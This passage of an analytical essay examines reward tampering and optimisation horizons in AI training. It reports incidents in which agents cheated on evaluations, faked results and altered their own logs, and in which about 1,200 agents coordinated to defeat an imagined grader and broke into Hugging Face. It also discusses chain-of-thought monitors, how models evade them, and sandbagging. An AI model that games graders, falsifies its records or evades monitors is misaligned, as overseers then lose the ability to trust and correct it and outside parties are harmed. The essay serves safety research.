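In these experiments, training on a flawed reward produced the gap, and a nearly tenfold increase in model size didn't remove it. They test the effect of training more directly than the DeepSeek comparison does, because each model serves as its own control. But the largest model is small by current standards, and gaming was the only kind of hacking the models could learn, because Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any of them on Tomato Watering, the world that tests tampering.

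They attribute the gap to a failure to explore. The models find the shortcut immediately and never try the intended route, so training has nothing better to reinforce. In Boat Race there may be a simpler reason. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 in observed reward for driving laps, and the trained models earned about 22 for going back and forth. If the training episodes had the same 50-step limit as the tests, training would have reinforced laps only slightly more than going back and forth, even in a model that tried both.

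None of the remedies they tried changed the outcome. They prompted the model to explore, let it see more of its past moves, added randomness to its choices, and used a training method that assigns credit to individual steps more precisely. That method still rewards a step partly for how the whole attempt turned out, so it doesn't shorten the horizon. The gridworld test in *MONA*, covered later, does vary the horizon.

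### When cheating distorts the measure of capability

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task the model can complete half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

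| How METR treats attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, the standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They differ so much partly because few tasks are long enough to be informative. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more. How METR scores a handful of attempts can therefore move the estimate by days.

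When METR excluded the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it had no data for several of the informative long tasks, so the model seems to have cheated especially often on long tasks. Those were presumably also the hard ones, as in Thaman's benchmark. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

The three estimates also make it hard to tell whether more capable models interfere more. If cheating counts as success, the models that cheat most will look the most capable, whatever the real relationship between capability and interference. A falling rate of interference would be ambiguous too. METR would be more worried if future models showed far less of this behaviour, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

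### METR's count of incidents

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done. One presented a fake screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished the job. Another accidentally saw the correct answer, then widened its margin of error so that its result wouldn't look suspiciously precise.

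METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws its 44 incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests. The total can't show how often agents misbehave or whether the problem is growing, because nobody knows how many runs the incidents came from.

Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. But that percentage can rise without any increase in cheating. Suppose a model cheats successfully on 5% of attempts at every level of difficulty. If it also succeeds honestly on 80% of attempts, cheating accounts for about 6% of its successes. If harder tasks cut its honest successes to 26% of attempts, the share rises to about 16%.

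Overall, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This pattern fits agents that act to get the current task marked as done, rather than the agent in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, which secures its reward indefinitely.

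### The Hugging Face incident

Two months later, a much larger group of agents tried to get around a grader and in the process attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents had sent each other.

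On July 7, OpenAI restarted experiments with a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. It launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found that they could leave messages for each other in an internal software repository. From July 8 to July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

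The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Within hours, the agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted those flags for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got its flag.

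The agents didn't know that. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So hundreds of agents divided up the work of defeating this second check. Some tried to swap the program they were supposed to attack for an easier one, some to interfere with the scorer, and others to alter their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contain altered entries, but all the alterations METR found were small trials. METR saw no evidence that the agents had found a general way past the scorer by July 13.

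The attack on Hugging Face began as part of this effort, because agents hoped that records of other test runs stored there would contain clues about the scorer. After one agent found a way into the company's systems on July 11, about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part. A large share of the runs ended at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

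METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so honest answers would have been of little use to them. Early coverage, including The Decoder's in July, had described the aim as stealing the answers to the test.

### Impossible tasks and an imagined check

For an agent with an impossible task, $r$ in the break-even calculation is zero, so any tampering attempt with some chance of success has a higher expected score than working on the task, provided the agent has time to finish the attempt, and these agents had days. The incident matches what the calculation predicts for agents that maximise their score, but these agents had almost no other way to score. It doesn't show how they would behave on a hard task that they could eventually solve.

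The score also wasn't used for training, because ExploitGym was an evaluation, so its scorer wasn't strictly part of a feedback channel. The agents pursued the score anyway, perhaps because earlier training on scored tasks carried over to anything that looks like one. Of the three motives that can earn the same reward in training, a desire for real task success fits their behavior worst, since many agents had decided the task couldn't be done and still tried to get the scorer to pass them. Reward-seeking and a habit of never giving up both fit well. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

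In Thaman's benchmark, protecting the grading files and rejecting badly formed answers removed about 40% of the exploits, and all four measures together removed nearly 90%. In ExploitGym, however, the agents that were mistaken about the second check expected stricter grading and interfered far more than they needed to. The difference may be that Thaman's tasks had honest solutions and a 15-minute limit, while many ExploitGym agents had no honest solution and plenty of time. No direct comparison exists, but developers probably shouldn't assume that a stricter check will deter an agent that can't pass honestly.

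Some agents also risked their own scores to help others. METR found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task, because the group could learn something about the scorer from the results. An agent that cares only about its own reward wouldn't do this. However, many of the volunteers had little to lose. They had already seen a flag obtained the wrong way, so they expected the imaginary check to fail them, or they had almost used up their budget. Agents that recruited volunteers argued that they had little to lose for these reasons.

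One agent, however, made a calculation close to the one a reward-seeker would make. The agent that first proposed planting a small program to report on the scorer after submission also prepared a more ambitious experiment of its own, but deleted it minutes before submitting. It had put the risk to its own task at more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, and the chance that the experiment would help at less than 5%. The record doesn't fit an account in which every agent worked for the group, or one in which every agent worked for itself. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of their helpfulness.

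Collaboration also changes the break-even calculation, which assumes that a single agent does all $k$ steps of preparation. When a thousand agents share their results, each one does only a small part of the work and can use discoveries made by agents that have already stopped running. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. If so, the number of agents that can communicate matters, as well as each agent's horizon and capability.

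Some of the details may be unreliable. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They report that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. Their data also covers only agents that found the message board, a small fraction of those OpenAI launched.

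The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the main model's training from the report. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If this raised the scores of any training attempts, the updates would have reinforced the behaviour. For understanding incentives, the most important open question about the incident is probably whether that happened.

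### An experiment that would isolate the horizon

None of these studies changes the optimisation horizon while keeping the model's capability and the rest of its training the same. Thaman varied the length and difficulty of tasks for finished models, and Çağatan and Zhao varied model size. METR's evidence comes from models that differ in many ways, most of them unpublished.

A suitable experiment would train several copies of one pretrained model on the same tasks, with the same rewards and number of attempts, varying only the optimisation horizon. The tasks would need two ways to tamper, one that increases reward immediately and one that takes, say, 20 steps of preparation first. According to the break-even calculation, the immediate kind should become more common in every copy, while the slow kind should become more common only in copies with a long enough horizon. If the slow kind increased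 equally in all of them, the horizon wouldn't be the cause.

A copy trained with a short horizon might tamper less only because it learned the honest task less well and is less capable. To reduce this risk, the researchers could give every step its own reward and compare the copies at points in training where their honest success rates match. All the copies would also need the same small initial tendency to try tampering, perhaps once in a thousand attempts, because training can't reinforce tampering that never occurs. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether the break-even horizon gets shorter as capability grows.

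Existing data may allow a partial test for the largest models. OpenAI gave its ExploitGym agents different budgets. It could look at copies of the same model that were given impossible tasks, and compare how often those with small and large budgets tried to interfere with the scorer. This would isolate the effect of having more time, but not the effect of the optimisation horizon, because all the copies came from the same training.

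The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs. They would search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, retrain models with parts of the data removed. That could show which training environments taught agents to interfere with the scorer. To learn whether the horizon mattered, a developer would also have to repeat one of those runs, counting fewer of the later rewards.

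## What chain of thought changes and what it leaves in place

Cohen suggested relying on chain of thought instead of long-horizon reinforcement learning, but developers can do this only if they can get useful reasoning without training it on results. The reasoning models that companies now sell learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so "chain of thought" can mean either an alternative to the training Cohen worries about or a product of it.

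### Three ways to get written reasoning

If a model has only been trained to predict human-written text, asking it to think step by step gives it more room to work and leaves a readable record, but adds no training incentive to tamper with feedback. Its training scored each prediction on the next token alone, and the following token came from the human text whatever the model predicted, so changing one prediction could not make later ones score better. The model might still suggest deleting a failing test, since programmers sometimes do that, but no training update follows to make the suggestion more likely next time.

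A developer can also train the reasoning on outcomes. The model writes its reasoning, gives an answer or issues commands, and gets a reward that depends on the result. Because the final reward is applied to every token of the reasoning, even a single reply can have an optimisation horizon of thousands of steps. This is long-horizon reinforcement learning with a readable record. A long horizon doesn't by itself give the model access to its feedback channel. A model that answers maths questions for a separate checking program has little to tamper with, but one with a command line has much more.

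A developer can also base reward on the reasoning text, for example by having a second model read it and penalise signs of cheating. The second model is then part of the feedback channel, as a human rater would be, and the reasoning is an action that affects the feedback.

| Use of chain of thought | What training rewards | Optimisation horizon | Incentive to tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a text predictor to reason aloud | Nothing new | One token, from the original training | None added |
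| Training the reasoning on outcomes | The final result | Every token up to the result | Yes, if the model can reach the channel |
| Rewarding the reasoning text | What a reader thinks of the text, often combined with the result | One step or the whole attempt, depending on how the developer adds up the scores | Yes, including an incentive to mislead the reader |

### The case for thinking in text

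Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether outcome-trained reasoning makes AI safer or more dangerous. The argument that it makes AI safer starts from the fact that a language model produces each token in one pass through its network. What happens inside a pass is hard to read, but anyone can read the text produced between passes.

Suppose developers want a model to do modular addition, such as working out that 6 + 2 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. They could train a large model on questions and answers until it answers directly. Or they could have a small model write out its steps, and reward the whole chain whenever the answer is right. If the two models end up equally accurate, the small one does more of its work in text that people can read.

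OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports a similar trade-off in practice. Models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation for each answer, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

Defenders of reasoning models concede that reinforcement learning makes any given network riskier, but they still prefer it to building a larger network with the same abilities and no visible reasoning. Critics object that this comparison holds capability fixed, whereas developers use reinforcement learning to build systems more capable than any they had before. So the two sides disagree mainly about what companies would build without reinforcement learning.

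Critics add that developers could use chain of thought without outcome training. Defenders answer that models trained only on web text aren't good enough at long chains of reasoning to compete. Some critics see that as an advantage because they would like progress to be slower anyway.

If tampering is the only concern, the large model in the modular addition example is the better of the two. It learned from correct answers one at a time, so its training gave it no reason to interfere with a score, whereas the small model's training reinforced whatever text came before a reward. How easy a system is to read therefore doesn't determine whether it has an incentive to tamper.

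There is also a dispute about how much the text reveals. Every token still comes from a hidden computation, so the written reasoning is at best a partial trace of it. The best reply is that some problems are too big for a single forward pass, so the model has to write intermediate results into the text. That seems right for hard problems, but the text may still hold those results in a form that a person can't understand.

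Outcome training can make a model's chain of thought harder to understand because it rewards text that leads to the right result, whether or not that text describes how the model got there. If a private shorthand works better than plain English, training will reinforce the shorthand. A model could also learn to put information into ordinary-looking sentences for its own later use. The loan-application experiment in *MONA*, covered later, tests this possibility.

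Defenders have suggested two ways to help keep the reasoning readable. Another model could paraphrase it at regular intervals, so that only its ordinary meaning gets through. Or one model could reason freely while a second writes the reply that users see, so that only the second is under pressure to sound acceptable. Neither method changes what earns reward. If a model plans to edit a failing test, it can still follow the paraphrased plan, and the test will still pass.

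### What a monitor caught during training

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues measured how much a model's chain of thought reveals. They monitored one of OpenAI's most advanced models, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, during its training. The model had to add features to existing code so that a set of tests passed. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, checked each attempt for signs that the model in training had skipped or rigged the tests. One version of this monitor received only the model's actions and outputs, and the other also received its reasoning.

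During training, the model discovered two hacks that worked almost everywhere. It could quit before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the testing framework skip them. The researchers could easily find both hacks afterwards with a text search, so they could count how many instances the monitors had missed.

| Hack | Caught from actions alone | Caught with reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
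| Quitting early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |

The monitor with access to the reasoning got this result without flagging everything. Of the attempts it flagged, 77% contained one of the two hacks, compared with 81% for the monitor that saw only actions. The other flagged attempts weren't necessarily false alarms, because both monitors checked for any kind of cheating. The monitor with access to the reasoning also caught rarer tricks, such as unpacking leftover files that contained the reference solution, or making a local copy of a software library to replace its checks.

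These are impressive numbers for a monitor that was a much worse programmer than the model it was watching, but they come from two simple and very common hacks. The researchers noticed the early exit at the same time as the monitor did, and they expected they would soon have found the other hack themselves. They hadn't found many hacks that the monitor missed, but they had no systematic way to count the misses.

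The monitor's flags didn't affect the model's reward. Both hacks spread to nearly every training environment while GPT-4o was flagging them, because each successful hack still counted as a pass. The hacking rate dropped only after the team fixed the bugs that made the hacks possible.

### When the monitor's verdict counts

A developer might therefore want to lower the reward for any attempt that the monitor flags. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model, which had to pass the tests without being flagged. It solved more tasks without hacking, and hacked less, than a model trained without the penalty. But it still hacked at a significant rate, and the monitor no longer caught it.

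This is unsurprising given the incentives. Suppose the bug-fixing model passes honestly on 30% of attempts, and the monitor catches 95% of the hacks that are evident from the model's reasoning. If the penalty reduces the reward for a caught hack from 1 to 0, these hacks earn 0.05 on average, compared with 0.3 for honest attempts. But a hack that the monitor doesn't recognise still earns 1. The penalty therefore discourages only the hacks that the monitor can recognise, and the model can game the monitor like any other grader.

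The researchers could see the problem only because they had built a separate check for cheating into the tasks. A developer without such a check would see the monitor stop flagging cheating and couldn't tell whether the model had become honest. The experiment is limited evidence, though, because the hacks were simple and the monitor read only the model's reasoning, not its actions. A complicated hack might be much harder to carry out without reasoning about it openly.

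The monitor can also filter finished work without affecting training. Baker and colleagues had the unpenalised model make up to 32 attempts at a task and took the first one the monitor accepted. By the middle of training, the monitor often rejected all 32, because the model was hacking most of the time and saying so in its reasoning. The developer then gets no usable code but learns that the model is hacking.

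Fixing the flaw behind a hack is better than penalising the hack, because it then stops earning reward whether or not the monitor would have noticed it. But if developers fix only the flaws that a monitor finds in the reasoning, they still slightly favour hacks that leave no trace in the text, and these could gradually become more common. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this. They also list several indirect pressures on the reasoning. A penalty for length might lead the model to do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Training the model's replies to follow a usage policy might also affect its reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

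Baker and colleagues recommend not training on the reasoning itself and keeping some outcome reward, so that the model has little incentive to censor what it writes. This is hard to reconcile with proposals to reward each step by an overseer's judgement, which would usually require judging the reasoning. They suggest that developers might apply such judgements to only part of the reasoning.

OpenAI has tried to follow the advice, with some lapses. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, the grader models had access to the reasoning. OpenAI investigated and found no sign that this had made the trained models harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis.

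In safety guidelines on September 29, 2026, OpenAI restated the rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Graders should also penalise models that exploit their test environment, and a separate live monitor should be able to pause a run before it causes harm. The graders therefore have to recognise an exploit from the model's actions alone. In the 2025 experiment, a monitor that saw only actions missed 40% of the instances of two very simple hacks. Graders in 2026 are presumably better, but the exploits are subtler too. Withholding the reasoning from graders to keep it readable means that some hacks will earn full reward even though the reasoning contains evidence of them.

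### How much the reasoning of 2026 models reveals

In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman found that models that show their reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits. The models rarely admitted wrongdoing in these rationales. For example, one model found a folder of grading data and reasoned that looking there first would be more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of logs. A monitor that searches for admissions would miss this, so it needs information about what the task required. A monitor that relied on the reasoning alone would also miss the remaining 28%, although Thaman's rules caught them from the log of actions. This is consistent with the 95% that Baker and colleagues report, because their monitor also had access to actions.

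The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote very openly about their plans. METR estimates that at least 20% of the agents it studied wanted to tamper with the record of their actions to fool an automated scorer they believed existed. They didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen that too. METR isn't sure why. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning, and the agents either knew this or had learned that what they wrote there didn't affect their score. They may also have got the idea from the paper describing the test, or from general knowledge of how such scorers work.

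If METR's guess about training is right, it supports keeping graders away from the reasoning. The agents put their effort into falsifying what they thought would be graded and left the rest alone. The attack went on for days while they recorded their intentions in plain text. That record helped METR investigate afterwards, but it didn't stop the agents.

Until recently there was also some evidence that reinforcement learning wasn't making reasoning less informative. OpenAI's study of monitorability found no meaningful decline on average from training at the scale companies were then using, although on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, their reasoning became shorter and harder to monitor during training. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered another reassurance, because a model that can't control what it writes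 while it reasons will have trouble keeping a plan out of the text.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, weakens both reassurances. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its reasoning, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its reasoning, compared with 16.1% for Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone don't explain the drop.

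The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, separates ordinary tests from adversarial ones, in which OpenAI gives the model an incentive to evade its monitors. The most worrying results come from the adversarial tests, where Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and takes this to mean that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning, but it is only limited reassurance because more capable models can do more tasks with little reasoning.

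None of this shows that Astra tampers more often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it respects security boundaries better. But flag counts are hard to interpret if the monitors rely on the models' reasoning. If a monitor catches 90% of one model's misbehaviour and 45% of another's, the second model gets half as many flags even if both misbehave equally often.

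It isn't clear that reinforcement learning caused the decline. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped Transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers several times before producing a token. Forkast links this design to less readable reasoning. The safety experts in Fortune's report were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Looping undermines the case for thinking in text, because a network that can work out more before each token needs to write less down.

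OpenAI now tests for monitorability during training and again before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six outside evaluators from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine claims including that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers, and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Apollo is right to test these claims separately, since either could be true without the other.

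### How detection changes the payoff

The earlier break-even example, with 20 steps of preparation and a 90% chance of success, gives a rough idea of what a monitor is worth. Suppose a monitor reads the agent's reasoning and catches a share $d$ of the attempts that would have worked, in time to stop them, and that a stopped attempt earns nothing. Tampering then has the higher expected return if

$$p\,(1-d)\,(T-k)\,R > T\,r$$

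If the monitor catches 20% of these attempts, the break-even horizon rises from 60 steps to 120. If it catches a third or more, tampering doesn't break even at any horizon. Even a monitor that is far from perfect can therefore make tampering less rewarding than honest work, provided that someone acts on its alarms and honest work earns a reasonably high reward.

The share of tampering attempts that a monitor catches can also fall. In this example, tampering earns far less reward than honest work when the monitor catches 95% of attempts. If a newer model's reasoning reveals less and the share drops to 30%, tampering again earns more than honest work beyond 420 steps. Stopping an attempt during training and giving it no reward also penalises it, which favours attempts that the monitor doesn't recognise.

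On an impossible task, where $r$ is zero, an agent with enough time still does better by tampering unless the monitor catches every attempt. The agents in the Hugging Face incident often wrote that their tasks were impossible. A developer who read that in time could have removed the reward for cheating on those tasks by withdrawing them.

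## Splitting tasks into parts, and training the result back into the model

A model that reasons aloud does the whole task in one long text, where each sentence can depend on everything before it. With decomposition, each call to a model gets only what it needs for its part of the task. A developer can train the same set of parts in several ways, and whether decomposition avoids the incentive to interfere with feedback depends on what the developer rewards.

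### One question, 63 calls

Ought, a research organisation that built an AI assistant for reading scientific literature, uses the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. The process first clarifies the question, for instance what kind of iron and what benefit the person hopes for, and then searches for papers. It checks whether each paper addresses the question for similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis of several trials, and whether the risk of bias is low enough. It drops any paper that fails a check and summarises the rest. If none survive, it relaxes the question and searches again.

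Suppose the search finds 20 papers. Asking three questions about each takes 60 calls, and clarifying, searching and summarising bring the total to 63. A call that checks whether a study was randomised is given only the study and that question. It can return a yes or no with the sentence that supports it, which a person or a second model can check in seconds, while an answer to the original question would take longer to check.

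The checks matter because 63 calls create many chances for error. If each call is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 63 are right only 53% of the time. If checking catches and corrects 90% of errors, that rises to 94%.

Separate calls also make it harder for a model to reason towards a conclusion it is already biased towards. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning (2023)*, from Anthropic, had models split questions into simpler subquestions and answer them in separate contexts. On several measures of faithfulness that were new at the time, the stated reasoning reflected the models' actual reasoning much better than ordinary chain of thought. Accuracy was somewhat lower, because separate contexts kept only part of the improvement that chain of thought brings. The experiment used short question-answering tasks and models from 2023,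 so it is weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

### Where the reward enters

If the developer runs the 63 calls by prompting alone and doesn't update the weights based on the final answer, nothing reinforces a call for influencing how someone scores it. The model may still have habits from earlier training. If it learned to exploit graders during outcome training, it could do the same when the task is split into parts.

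Prompting can also select for errors without any training. In the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, one reader describes an agent whose proposed actions need approval from an overseer model. If the developer sets the agent up to get most of its proposals accepted, the agent may end up optimising against the overseer. Suppose the overseer wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers, and the system keeps trying until one gets through. The probability that a bad answer gets through within 100 attempts is 87%. But the weights don't change, so the system starts afresh on the next question, and the developer can limit the number of attempts.

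Training the whole assembly on its final result brings the long horizon back. Let $x_i$ be what call $i$ sees, $a_i$ what it returns, and $R$ the user's rating of the summary. The policy-gradient update is then

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i=1}^{63} (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$$

The final rating now reinforces every call, including those that were only supposed to report a fact about one study. Suppose users like 70% of summaries that give a clear answer and 50% of those that call the evidence mixed. Dropping an awkward trial then raises the expected reward by 0.06 if it makes a clear answer 30 percentage points more likely. The call that judges the risk of bias can see which trials found no effect, so training can teach it to find fault with them while still returning an ordinary yes or no. If a call could write to the file that stores the ratings, training would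 also reinforce tampering with them.

Ought uses MuZero to illustrate that the names of parts may say little about what they do after such training. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has separate networks for representing the board, predicting the next state and choosing moves. Training optimises them together for reward, so the "prediction" network needn't describe the game in a way a person could use. WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, was a milder case. It kept a human-designed sequence of steps but learned which searches led to highly rated final answers.

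A developer could instead reward each part for its own outcome. Ought describes Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services*, a proposal for building advanced AI out of many specialised services, as close to this approach. In the iron example, the developer could reward the search call based on how many of its papers pass the screening. The search call would then have an incentive to influence the screening rather than the user's rating, because the screening is now its feedback channel. It might favour papers whose abstracts merely sound rigorous.

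The time horizon of each part's incentive depends on how long its outcome takes. Screening takes minutes, so a screening service would have only a short-horizon incentive. But a service that launches products and earns reward from the following year's sales would have a long-horizon incentive, even if the developer had separated it neatly from the other services.

| What the developer trains | Optimisation horizon | What a part could gain by controlling |
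|---|---|---|
| Nothing; only prompts the parts | None added | Nothing, unless earlier training left such habits |
| All parts on the final result | All later calls | The final rating |
| Each part on its own outcome | Until that outcome arrives | Whatever measures its outcome |
| Each part on an overseer's evaluation of its output | One call, if training counts only that evaluation | The overseer's evaluation |

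### Ought's case for supervising the process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, Ought, 2022) recommends breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, then training on human demonstrations or feedback for each. One reason is that the system then has no outcome measure to game. Another is that developers have no outcomes to train on for some of the most important tasks. For example, they can't wait 30 years to score a forecast of a policy's effects. Outcome data is much easier to collect for keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation, so outcome training will tend to make AI good at those things first.

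A system that splits tasks into parts is hard to keep that way. Ought concedes that a developer could almost always do better on any single measure by starting with a sensible decomposition and then training it end to end. Computer vision and language processing both started with structured systems, which were later replaced by end-to-end training.

Its answer is that an advanced process-based system could protect its own structure. For example, one part might propose changing some weights to improve overall results, and a reviewing part might reject the change because the components would no longer have clear roles. One reader objected that the system's maintainers would have little reason to include such a reviewer, since they would be under strong pressure to improve the outcome. I think the objection succeeds against this mechanism, but the reader's own suggestion seems more promising.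 A company building a robot arm might combine a general vision network with a general movement network because that costs less than training a new network for every robot. Modular systems could then survive for commercial reasons, at least where training is the main expense.

Another reader doubted that large process-based systems would be easier to understand, arguing that if we know what a system was optimised for, we may be able to predict its behaviour better than that of a program with thousands of lines of hand-written code. This is fair for ordinary bugs but less reassuring for tampering, because we would expect a system optimised for a score to get a high score whether or not it did the work. The reader is still right that people have limited time for supervision, and that checking 63 small steps badly could be worse than checking one result well.

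### Agents with goals written in English

*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) makes a more ambitious claim for agents built from language model calls. A *language agent* there is one that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. A program repeatedly prompts a language model to summarise what the agent has observed, update its beliefs and plan what to do next. In one simulated town of such agents, a character called Sam Moore woke up with the goal of running for local office and spent the day talking to the other residents about it.

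Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that writing goals in English avoids badly specified rewards. Researchers once rewarded a robot for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one. The robot flipped the brick over instead. A language agent told to put the red brick on the blue one wouldn't treat flipping it as success. People could also read the agent's plans and stop it if they saw something dangerous.

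They illustrate the benefit with an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher. Given that someone builds artificial general intelligence, Carlsmith's figures put the probability of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it at

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 10\%$$

The factors are the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that this permanently disempowers humanity, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third by ten and the second by two, which gives about 0.05%. When they instead cut the first and third by half and the second by a quarter, they get 1.9%. They offer these numbers only as illustrations, and the result depends heavily on the chosen reductions.

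The weakest part of the case is its assumption about the underlying model. They argue that the model has no incentive to mislead anyone, because nobody tells it that its outputs drive an agent and its weights don't change while the agent runs. A commenter replied that companies already adjust these weights by evaluating the model's behaviour on relatively long tasks. A model could learn from this that it is part of an agent, and would then have an incentive to steer the agent. Kirk-Giannini answered that a model trained in that way and left to act in the world isn't what they mean by a language agent, and that they claim only that some ways of building one are safer.

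That defends the design but gives up much of the forecast, since the low estimates also depend on companies widely using such agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves expected language agents to struggle with tasks that need practice or experimentation, and suggested adding reinforcement learning for narrow skills.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also given their task in plain English. They understood the instruction to use one specified flaw and tried to get around it anyway, so the language model's common sense wasn't the problem. Stating a goal clearly in English doesn't undo what earlier training taught the model to do when it can't reach that goal.

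Inchul Yum (2024) raises a different objection, that agents which are easier to align are also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, accepts that misuse is a serious risk but replies that many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, would come from better AI whether or not anyone solved alignment. He adds that Yum's comparison leaves out the risk of losing control. The dispute matters for whether language agents are good overall, but it doesn't affect whether they tamper with feedback.

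### Why Christiano wants to distil

Replying to Cohen in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano agrees that it would be safest not to build powerful AI for a very long time, but thinks this would need strong global coordination. He also guesses that human-level models that only reason aloud won't be competitive enough, so he wants to distil the results of chain of thought and decomposition into the model.

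In the iron example, the developer would run the 63-call process on many health questions and train a model to give the final answer in one call. Without this step, splitting each of the 63 calls into 63 smaller ones would bring the total to 3,969 calls per answer. If distillation worked perfectly, 63 calls to the new model would do the same work. Christiano hopes that repeating this cycle will lead from models weaker than people to trustworthy models stronger than people.

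The developer has to choose what to reward in the distillation step. Write $A(x)$ for the answers the slow process gives to question $x$, and $V(x,y)$ for an overseer's evaluation of answer $y$. The two safer options are:

$$\text{imitation: } \max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim A(x)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] \qquad \text{evaluation: } \max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[V(x,y)\right]$$

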